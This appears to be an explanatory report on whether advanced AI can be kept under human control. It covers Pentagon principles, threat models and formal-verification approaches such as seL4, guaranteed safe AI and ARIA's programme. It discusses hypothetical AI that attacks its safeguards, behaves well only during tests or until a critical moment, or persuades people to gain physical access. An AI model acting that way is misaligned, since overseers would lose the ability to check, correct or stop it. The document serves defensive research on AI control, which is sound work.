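# Governability of advanced AI against strong adversaries: what a guarantee of human control would require

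## What "governable" means, and which adversaries are assumed

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is governable if people can set limits on what it does, check that the limits hold, and correct the system or stop it. Most software meets this description because an administrator can close the program and it stays closed. Advanced AI is harder to govern because developers now build systems that carry out long tasks on their own, sometimes with access to money, code or machinery. The weights of such a system, the learned numbers that make it up, are also worth stealing, because anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

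Human control can fail because the AI itself may work against the people in charge of it, or because other people may attack the staff and machines used to control it. Whether a system counts as governable depends on which of these adversaries we assume and how strong we assume they are. Security engineers write these assumptions down in a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do, and what they assume it cannot do. A guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds for every behaviour of the AI if a list of assumptions is true. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can give such a guarantee for human control.

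Writers in this field often use what an AI "wants" or "intends" as shorthand for the outcomes its behaviour steers towards. These words do not imply anything about inner experience.

### The off switch as a principle of policy

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its combat and non-combat uses of the technology should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle, as stated in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate ...". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that there has to be a way to turn the system off.

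It is less clear who turns the system off. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that recommended the principles, debated this in 2019. Under its original text, AI systems were to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended escalatory or other behaviour. Some members thought this left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, and the board changed the text to require a capacity "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The department then adopted a version without the words "human or automated". Read strictly, the adopted sentence leaves open whether the ability to deactivate belongs to the machine or to the people who run it. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, interpret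 it as belonging to the agency that deploys the system. That is surely the better reading, since a system that alone decides when to disengage is not under human control.

The principle also has a weaker legal standing than its wording suggests. The department reaffirmed it in May 2021 and added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Alissa Czyz, who directed that review, described the tenets as a memo and not a department instruction in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Her team surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects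 were at an early stage, but the result matters for governability because the principle ties deactivation to unintended behaviour, which operators will not see if they are not monitoring the system.

US policy in 2026 has turned to who controls AI systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days so that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts respect the chain of command. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it also has agencies write contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical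 systems without federal approval. Under such a contract, a company that came to think its own model dangerous could not shut it down in military use without that approval. Similarly, GAO reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 redefined "Responsible AI" to mean using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

These measures move control from the developer to the state. A claim that a system is governable is incomplete without the name of the person or office that can govern it.

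### Rules that hold whatever the AI wants

A stricter idea of governability comes from computer security. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that receives sensor readings and sends commands to motors, brakes or valves in a system where mistakes are serious. The paper requires that every command reaching the machinery follow human rules, even if the AI is trying to cause a catastrophe. It proposes enforcing the rules with an external mechanism that checks each command and that the AI cannot alter, so the argument does not depend on the AI's training, goals or honesty.

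They object to off switches mainly because people react too slowly. A modern processor core executes billions of instructions a second, while a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical movement. At three billion instructions a second, the machine can execute about 300 million before the person starts to move. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage a little, because an instruction is not in itself a harm and physical events, such as a car leaving the road, take time. The comparison is reasonable for actions that happen entirely in software, such as a payment or a deletion.

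The Pentagon's principle and the requirement set by Wang and colleagues have different weaknesses. An off switch can stop behaviour that nobody foresaw, but only once someone notices it, and some harm may already have been done. Rules enforced in advance can prevent harm, but only if somebody thought to write them. Wang and colleagues assume that people can define a reasonable set of safety rules for foreseeable risks, and they place the completeness of those rules outside the scope of their paper. The two approaches are compatible, since a rule that blocked every command would itself be an off switch. Anyone who wants to set limits, check them and still have a remedy if those limits prove wrong has reason to ask for both.

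### Reliability, alignment, corrigibility and containment

Several neighbouring words describe something desirable in an AI system, and people often use them as if they implied control.

Reliability concerns performance. The Pentagon's "reliable" principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance within those uses throughout the system's life. Pistillo and Stix draw a shorter definition from the Pentagon's testing guidebook, in which a reliable model performs its intended task well every time and can be counted on to do nothing undesirable. An artillery shell can be very reliable in this sense even though nobody can call it back after it is fired.

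A misaligned system has goals, and therefore behaviour, that differ from what people intended. Pistillo and Stix point out that these people may be its developers or its users, so a model can be aligned with the company that made it but not with the agency that bought it. An insider or an agent of a foreign state might also cause misalignment deliberately, by building it into a model or by tampering with an aligned one.

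Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition not to resist correction or shutdown by its overseers. Governability differs in that it concerns people's power to correct the system, which depends on working hardware, honest staff and legal authority as much as on anything in the model. Containment means limiting the effects an AI can have outside its assigned environment. A sealed system that nobody can inspect or modify is well contained but only partly governable.

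Three imaginary cases pull these ideas apart.

| Case | Reliable | Aligned | Corrigible | Contained | Governable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient model whose weights a thief has copied | Yes | With the developer, until the thief retrains the copy | Yes, towards whoever runs it | No | The original is; the copy is not, except by the thief |
| A hostile model that its operators can switch off at once | No | No | No | Not by the switch alone | In part |
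| A well-behaved model that nobody could stop | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Not necessarily | No |

Obedience does not protect a model against theft, and may even help the thief, because a stolen copy follows the thief's instructions as readily as the original follows the developer's. The model's character has not changed, but the developer can no longer limit, inspect or stop the copy. Laboratory tests of the model's behaviour could not have revealed this problem, because it lies in the developer's physical security, network security and staff.

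The two definitions give different results for a hostile model with a working switch. The model has a means of deactivation, which is the feature stated most plainly in the Pentagon's principle. Wang and colleagues would reject it, because the harm may be complete before anyone reaches the switch. The usefulness of the switch depends largely on detection. The model's hostility matters little if the operators can tell in time that something is wrong, but if it behaves impeccably until the critical moment, nobody has a reason to press the switch. The entry is therefore "in part", because the means of stopping exists but limits and checks have to come from somewhere else.

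A model that does no harm can still be ungovernable, though people tend to resist this verdict. Suppose a hospital network depends on a scheduling system so completely that disconnecting it would kill patients. The system may be corrigible, in that it would accept correction, while nobody is in a position to correct it. It behaves well now, but if an update, an intruder or a change in circumstances altered its behavior, the hospital network would have no remedy. Governability is protection against such changes, so it can't be judged by whether the system has done harm yet.

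### Error, manipulation and attack from the AI's side

Wang and colleagues sort the dangers that come through the AI into three classes. T1 is misjudgement, in which the AI issues an unsafe command because it has misread its sensors or produced a confident falsehood, with no adversary present. T2 is manipulation, in which outside interference with the AI causes the unsafe command. T3 is active attack, in which the AI itself tries to bypass, disable or subvert the safeguards.

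They define T2 inconsistently. In the introduction, it means that the AI issues unsafe commands with malicious intent, but in the formal threat model it means that outsiders have manipulated or compromised the AI. A misaligned model that gives harmful orders through its ordinary channels and never touches a safeguard therefore fits T2 as the introduction defines it, but fits none of the classes in the formal model. The formal definition is still more useful because it separates an attack *on* the AI from an attack *by* the AI, which require different responses. After manipulation, defenders look for the intruder and restore the model, whereas a hostile model has no sound version to restore. The assumption about intent, described below, then covers the misaligned model that leaves its safeguards alone. These distinctions don't matter for a mechanism that inspects commands, since a bad command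 looks the same whatever produced it.

The paper also rates existing remedies: better models, alignment training and human intervention are partial answers to T1 and no answer to T2 or T3. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the table is harsher than the text, which grants that alignment helps with certain cases of T2. The T3 rating is easier to accept, because a safeguard that works by shaping the AI's goals cannot protect people when that shaping has failed.

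The extreme threat model combines all these classes at full strength. It assumes that the AI has the worst possible intent, deliberately seeking catastrophic outcomes, and that its intelligence is unlimited. Such an AI knows the full design and source code of the system and of everything the system depends on, can find all vulnerabilities, and can work out the best strategy to exploit them.

The guarantee depends on limits to what even this adversary can do. Wang and colleagues assume that the AI and the machinery it controls run on physically separate devices, and that the AI can attack only through software and networks, so the paper does not cover physical tampering. Their argument also relies on cryptography, which is secure only against an opponent with finite computing power. The adversary can therefore have complete knowledge and perfect cunning but not unlimited computing power, a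 limit that the phrase "infinite intelligence" somewhat obscures.

### Criminals, insiders and states

Human attackers can physically handle equipment, carry a valid pass, offer a bribe or threaten someone's family, so the extreme threat model does not cover them as weaker cases. A technician of ordinary ability who can open the cabinet has a capability that the all-knowing AI is assumed to lack. A safeguard might therefore withstand unlimited intelligence on the network but fail against a person with simple tools and physical access to the hardware.

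Criminals mostly want money. They may steal a model to sell it, use it in fraud or extort its owner, but they will usually go elsewhere if the theft would cost more than it earns. Insiders, such as engineers, contractors and system administrators, already have legitimate access, and they may act from greed, grievance, conviction or fear. States can be patient, spend heavily and use their legal power over companies and people within their borders, and they may want to sabotage a rival's system as well as copy it. These groups differ greatly in resources, but they also work together. For example, a state that wants a model's weights may find it easier to recruit an insider than to defeat the network's security.

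Of the adversaries in this range, states worry practitioners most. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They scored a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets highest for importance. The paper also calls for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, and judges that the threat from states exceeds what any single company can handle. Several of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and would gain if readers took the advice, and the research organisation RAND put the paper through independent review for that reason. The ranking is expert opinion from a small group, but the agenda also covers AI agents that act against the infrastructure they run on, which shows that people who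 do this work plan for hostile humans and hostile software together.

Human attacks damage control in different ways. Theft creates a copy of the system that the rightful overseers cannot reach. Sabotage can disable the limits on the system or the means of stopping it. The least visible attack targets the people entitled to set the limits. If an attacker corrupts or coerces them, the enforcement machinery may still work perfectly but enforce the attacker's rules, so strengthening it does not help. The separation between human and machine adversaries may also not last, because an AI that could persuade or pay a person to act for it would gain the physical access that the extreme threat model denies it.

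### Why engineers design for the worst case

The extreme threat model sets a standard for the design, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a load of traffic and wind that it may never carry. Adopting the model doesn't require believing that the AI it describes exists or ever will.

Security goes further than bridge-building because an attacker, unlike the wind, can look for the weakest point. Suppose that a safeguard blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful commands. This is a good record against random errors, and one can calculate the remaining risk. But it gives almost no assurance against an opponent who can search for a command that gets through and then use it every time, because the probability of failure then depends on what the opponent chooses to do after seeing the defence. Estimates based on past attacks have the same weakness.

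Cryptographers reached this position long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system, so that only the key need be secret. Modern cryptography follows the same rule, and Wang and colleagues note that its proofs remain valid when the algorithms and code are public. They illustrate the margin of security with a 256-bit key, which has 2^256 possible values. If each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core, 3-gigahertz processor, and each core tested one key per clock cycle, finding the key would take about 6 × 10^47 years on average. Cleverness does not speed up blind guessing, but a clever adversary might find a better method. Cryptographers have not proved that no such method exists. They assume it, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

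Designing for the worst case also means that the operator does not need to know why the AI issued a command, which may be impossible to determine. A rule that holds for every command the AI could issue covers those that come from error, manipulation or malice. This matters a great deal when nobody can read a system's goals directly, because an operator who relies on a defence that works only against honest mistakes has to know that the system is honest.

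Designing for the worst case has drawbacks. Strict limits block useful actions along with dangerous ones, and money spent defending against a hypothetical, unlimitedly intelligent adversary can't be spent on basic security. It is still disputed whether designing against unlimited intelligence makes sense. A worst-case guarantee also covers only the attackers that fit its assumptions, so an attacker outside those assumptions can bypass it without violating it.

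### The working vocabulary of a guarantee

The trusted base is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because the guarantee depends on these parts whether or not they deserve trust. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the trusted base includes a security chip, an operating system, the devices that approve new rules and the people who hold the keys to those devices. A failure in any part can break the guarantee, so designers try to keep the trusted base small, and a sensible attacker would start by listing what is in it.

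A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every action a system takes before it takes effect, cannot be altered by that system, and is small enough to verify. Operating systems use the idea to decide whether a program may open a file. All three conditions are necessary. If some actions go unchecked, an adversary will use those. If the adversary can alter the monitor, its decisions can't be trusted, and if the monitor is too large to examine fully, its owners can't be sure it works. The external checking mechanism in *Governable AI* is designed to meet these conditions. A second AI model set to watch the first usually does not meet them, because a large model is far too complicated to verify fully.

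Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, even when there are too many to test. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, and tests could try only a tiny fraction of them. The participants surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification ninth among their top ten priorities, with the aim of provably preventing specific actions such as unauthorised removal of data.

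A safety proof covers only the harms included in its safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes or actions are forbidden. Some specifications concern only the program, such as "never command a speed above 30 miles an hour", and developers can prove that the program meets them by examining its code. Others, such as "never hit a pedestrian", concern events outside the program. Proving these also requires a world model, a formal description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and any mistake in that model can make the guarantee false in practice. Where no proof is available, developers can still offer a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case may include proofs, but it may also rest on tests, operating records and expert judgement, which readers have to weigh as they would any other evidence.

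## What a safety guarantee promises, and on what conditions

A safety guarantee has the form "if these assumptions are true, no behaviour of the AI violates the specification". This is a strong claim because it covers behaviour that nobody has observed or imagined. If an assumption is false, the claim is still logically true, but operators can't use it to conclude anything about the AI they are running.

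Tests support a weaker kind of claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) treats a million miles without a failure as evidence that a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a run, so at 95% confidence the run supports only a rate below about three per million. The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. An AI that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would pass without revealing how it behaves the rest of the time.

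### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a family of designs "guaranteed safe AI". Each design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and issues a certificate that other people can audit. The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

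| Component | Question it answers | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen if the AI did this? | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable? | Rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
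| Verifier | How likely is a violation, at most? | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The highest grade of world model applies when no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A rule about the AI's own commands can meet this condition.

An appendix to the paper states the scheme mathematically. The AI chooses actions by a policy, π, which gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier, V, computes or estimates that value, and the system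 qualifies if the result V(π, m) lies within a permissible range.

Suppose the public will accept a warehouse robot if the probability that it strikes a person during an hour's work is at most one in a million. Let ψ be the highest value of that probability across everything the world model allows. If the verifier shows that ψ is at most 0.4 in a million, the robot passes. If the verifier can only show that ψ is at most one in a thousand, the robot fails, even though it may be safe. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as Dalrymple and colleagues want for systems above some threshold of risk.

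They allow a quantitative guarantee to take several forms. It may be a formal proof that the system always satisfies the specification, for all inputs, relative to the world model. It may be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, it may be an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the computer runs longer. This estimate is much weaker, because the operator has to decide today and the current figure may be badly wrong. When they discuss the verifier in detail, they set a higher standard, under which a strong guarantee needs a proof, a sound bound, or at least a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

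Under the definition, the specification should also encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possibilities. Covering all these effects is a reasonable requirement for a robot arm in a cage but an extremely demanding one for a system that talks to millions of people.

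Writing the specification is hard too. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm, which they call a starting point. Under this definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have caused a better one. Before a computer could apply this definition, someone would have to supply a value for each outcome, a default for each situation and a causal model linking events to outcomes. Developers can specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system that optimises for this substitute may satisfy it without preventing harm.

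### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue more boldly in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Both later co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple.

Their first premise is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. This is correct, and it makes proof appealing to anyone designing for the extreme threat model, in which the adversary's intelligence has no limit. But a proof applies to the real machine only as far as the machine matches its formal description.

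They next argue that a system without a proof of safety has a flaw that a sufficiently powerful adversary may find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. This is right for a fully described finite machine, because one could in principle check every state. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory already has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. An engineer who has no proof therefore can't conclude that a flaw exists. The argument is weaker still for physical systems. If our written physics does not imply that a drone is safe, then an accident happens in some world that fits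 that physics, but not necessarily in ours.

The third premise, which has held up best over time, is that AI will make proofs easy to find. A proof is a string of symbols, so finding one is a search through a space that grows exponentially with length, and computers have become very good at such searches in chess and Go. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard library called Metamath in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. A blind search for a proof of 40 binary symbols faces 2^40 candidates, about 1.1 trillion, but two independent halves of 20 symbols each have only about 2.1 million candidates between them.

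Checking a proof, by contrast, is easy. The Metamath checker is about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People would therefore have to understand the specification and the checker, but they would not have to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro combine this with proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets stated rules. They propose a worldwide standard for hardware that will not run powerful programs without such a proof.

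The conclusion that this is the only path is stronger than the premises allow. If all of them are true, they imply that certainty about a system requires a proof, but not that anyone can write the specification that matters most, or that every chip manufacturer will adopt the standard. The paper's wording varies from "the only path" in the title to "may be the only guaranteed solution" near the end. The more cautious wording is easier to defend, but someone could reasonably accept it and still choose methods that offer less than certainty if the important properties couldn't be proved.

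The proposal also differs from how companies now build AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. AI would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that a system might already have to be an AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They hope that separate tools for analysing networks will extract this knowledge earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme is less restrictive, since it can check a system's outputs even if nobody understands how the system works.

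### What the seL4 proof delivered

The best evidence of what proof can do for a real system comes from seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein (2009) described seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel with a full formal proof of functional correctness, meaning that its code does precisely what its specification describes. The seL4 project later proved that the compiled program matches the source code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. It also proved that the specification implies the intended security properties. The proofs now cover Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, though not all to the same depth.

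Such a kernel could help govern an AI. If the AI runs as an ordinary program and its operators have set the permissions correctly, the AI cannot overwrite the memory of a separate program that checks its commands. This holds however intelligent the AI is, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. This guarantee is a direct example of Tegmark and Omohundro's first premise.

Verified components have an encouraging record in practice. HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, put such components into real vehicles and had specialists attack them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann reports that components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter.

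According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code. Design, documentation, coding and proof took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve of those went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

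The financial cost is less alarming. seL4 cost under $400 per line, excluding the one-off investment in tools, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team. That was only two to three times the cost of a comparable kernel without any proof. But mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, with perhaps one to three bugs in every thousand, as Heiser (2026) notes. At the seL4 rate, a system of 20 million lines would cost $8 billion and need more than 500 million lines of proof. Even that is optimistic, because proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, as Ammann observes. Until AI lowers the cost, developers can afford to verify only small components, which is one more reason to keep the trusted base small.

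The exclusions are as instructive as the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them openly:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A few hundred lines of low-level assembly code are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or behave themselves.
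- For the claim that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing, from which one program may infer what another is doing.

Researchers are working on the timing problem, but proofs alone cannot solve it. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests on Intel-type and Arm processors that lacked instructions for clearing parts of their internal state, which left some timing channels impossible to close. The owners of those processors would need different hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have also compromised some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. The proofs still hold, because they never covered these matters. The seL4 developers themselves say that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

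### The arithmetic of uncertain assumptions

A guarantee is only as credible as its assumptions taken together, and small doubts add up. Suppose that a guarantee for an AI-controlled machine has five assumptions:

1. The processor works as its model describes.
2. Nobody has tampered with it.
3. The unverified start-up code is correct.
4. The sensors report accurately.
5. The world model covers the situation the machine is in.

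Suppose also that each of the five assumptions has at most a 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 5 × 2% = 10%. All five assumptions, and therefore the guarantee, hold with a probability of at least 90%. This lower bound applies whether or not the assumptions are independent. Independence would raise it only to 0.98^5, or about 90.4%.

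A more rigorous proof would not raise the 90%, because even a perfect proof removes only the risk of an error in the reasoning, which for a machine-checked proof is already tiny compared with 10%. To reach 99.9% confidence by this method, the engineers would have to reduce the doubt about each assumption from 2% to 0.02%. With fifty assumptions at 2% each, the doubts add up to 100% and the method gives no assurance. Even if those assumptions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be only 36%.

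A guarantee also weakens as the period it covers grows. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and conclude that a proof covering n steps should give confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day but only about 7% after thirty days. This is one reason they suggest that operators approve an AI system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues.

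These figures are lower limits, because a disaster may not follow when an assumption fails and the guarantee lapses. The figures are also judgements, since nobody can measure the chance that a world model has missed something important. The figure for tampering is the most doubtful, because past failure rates don't reliably predict what a deliberate attacker will do.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

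The main objection to the programme concerns the world model. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and we have no complete set of rules for the physical and biological world. Critics note that engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but had no proof that it would land safely. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they will not crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money to any manufacturer.

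Safety is harder to prove when it depends on biology. Suppose that someone wants a proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful to people. They would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus would do to a human body over months or years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was at the edge of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would require sufficiently detailed measurements of the body's starting condition. For a chatbot, it is not even clear what to simulate, because a reply may end up in a private message or in a politician's speech.

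Critics add that AI has become good at finding proofs but may not help with the bottleneck, which is modelling and measurement, where experts have already spent decades. A buyer can also check the logic of a certificate in seconds and still not know whether the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof. Supporters of verification accept this last point, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems, since a proof is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which system it describes.

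One reply is that a world model can be cautious without being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. For example, a car's designers can assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to some generous speed, and prove that the car can always stop in time, without predicting what she will do. This answers a good part of the objection, but the more possibilities the model includes, the less the system is allowed to do. A car that allows for any pedestrian suddenly sprinting may never move on a crowded street. For a chatbot, a model cautious enough to cover everything a reader might do with a reply would probably forbid all replies.

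Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is ingenious but unconvincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps with corrections along the way, whereas the defender's model has to cover every plan. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, but writing down an uncertain belief does not make it certain enough to support a guarantee.

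A more effective reply is to seek a weaker guarantee. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make anything harmful is probably hopeless, but proving that it will not make any sequence on a fixed list is an ordinary software problem. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of guarantee, which has confused the debate. They mention machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens, but they also describe an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The objection is very strong against the second proposal but weak against the first. However, the first gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

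The proofs that hold up best are about machines only. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials, and chips that stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. Some of these still depend on physical facts, since a chip restricted to one area needs an authentic position signal, but none requires a model of human biology or politics. This matters for governability because the ability to limit, check and stop a system depends largely on machines of this sort. No one can prove that an AI acting widely in the world will do no harm, but proving that the mechanism which limits it works as designed is a much smaller task, and seL4 shows that engineers can complete tasks of that kind.

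### The research programme in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple originally directed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. In an early description, ARIA promised safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It hoped a working demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

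In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive without it. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its first field of application. One possible demonstration Dalrymple named was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

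Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. A call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027, so its main results are still to come.

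ARIA's stated reasons for this are the speed of AI progress and the failure of its earlier hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, rather than the critics' objections. Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, however, she expects that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. That is a large concession, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the epidemic.

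As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, people's trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people must understand and audit these carefully. Under her plan, AI would also help write the specifications. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof from a hostile AI, but it cannot detect a gap in a specification that the AI could exploit. The programme's open questions, according to Ammann, include how far its methods depend on the AI helpers being aligned and reliable, and whether researchers should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

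## Enforcing rules outside the AI system

If people can verify a small mechanism but not a large neural network, they can leave the AI unverified and put a verified gate between it and whatever it controls. In Wang and colleagues' Governable AI framework, that gate is a rule enforcement module, and a surrounding platform protects the module and its rules from tampering. Their running example is a self-driving car.

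### One command, from the AI to the steering

The car has two computers. One runs the AI. The other, the controller, runs the enforcement module and connects to the cameras, radar, steering, motor and brakes. The AI has no direct connection to this equipment, so it can act only by sending commands to the module.

Suppose the car is doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the AI orders the wheels to turn 20 degrees to the left. One of the paper's sample rules limits the steering angle according to speed. If the limit at this speed is 3 degrees, the module changes 20 to 3 and sends the corrected command to the steering. Other rules can make the module return an error, so that the AI has to try again, or replace the command with "no operation", so that the steering receives nothing. The controller's operating system allows only the module to use the ports that lead to the steering, motor and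 brakes.

The module's rules must be simple enough that its designers can hope to test or verify it completely, as a reference monitor requires. The rules cannot involve probabilities or recursion, and each must reduce to something like a true-or-false expression or a decision tree. The module only enforces a minimum standard for the AI's performance, so it will approve a slow or foolish route that breaks no rule.

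### One rule, from its authors to the car

The rules are data, separate from the module's code. For cars, transport specialists would draft them in near-ordinary English and a traffic authority would approve them. An interpreter inside the module then turns the text into formal expressions, so officials can change a limit without help from programmers. But because the car follows the interpreter's version of the text, the interpreter is part of the trusted base, and careful officials would want to see its output before approving any rules.

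Approval is a digital signature. The signer has a private key that nobody else can use, and every module carries the matching public key.

1. The signer plugs a USB key into an offline terminal, which can stay switched off between signings.
2. The terminal computes a hash of the rule file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. A chip in the USB key signs the hash. The private key never leaves this chip.
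4. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the car. The channel need not be secure, because the next step detects tampering.
5. The module computes the hash of the file it has received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.
6. If the signature is valid and the version number is right, the module loads the rules.

The version number matters because an old rule's signature stays valid forever. The prototype checks this number, but the paper's proof leaves it out.

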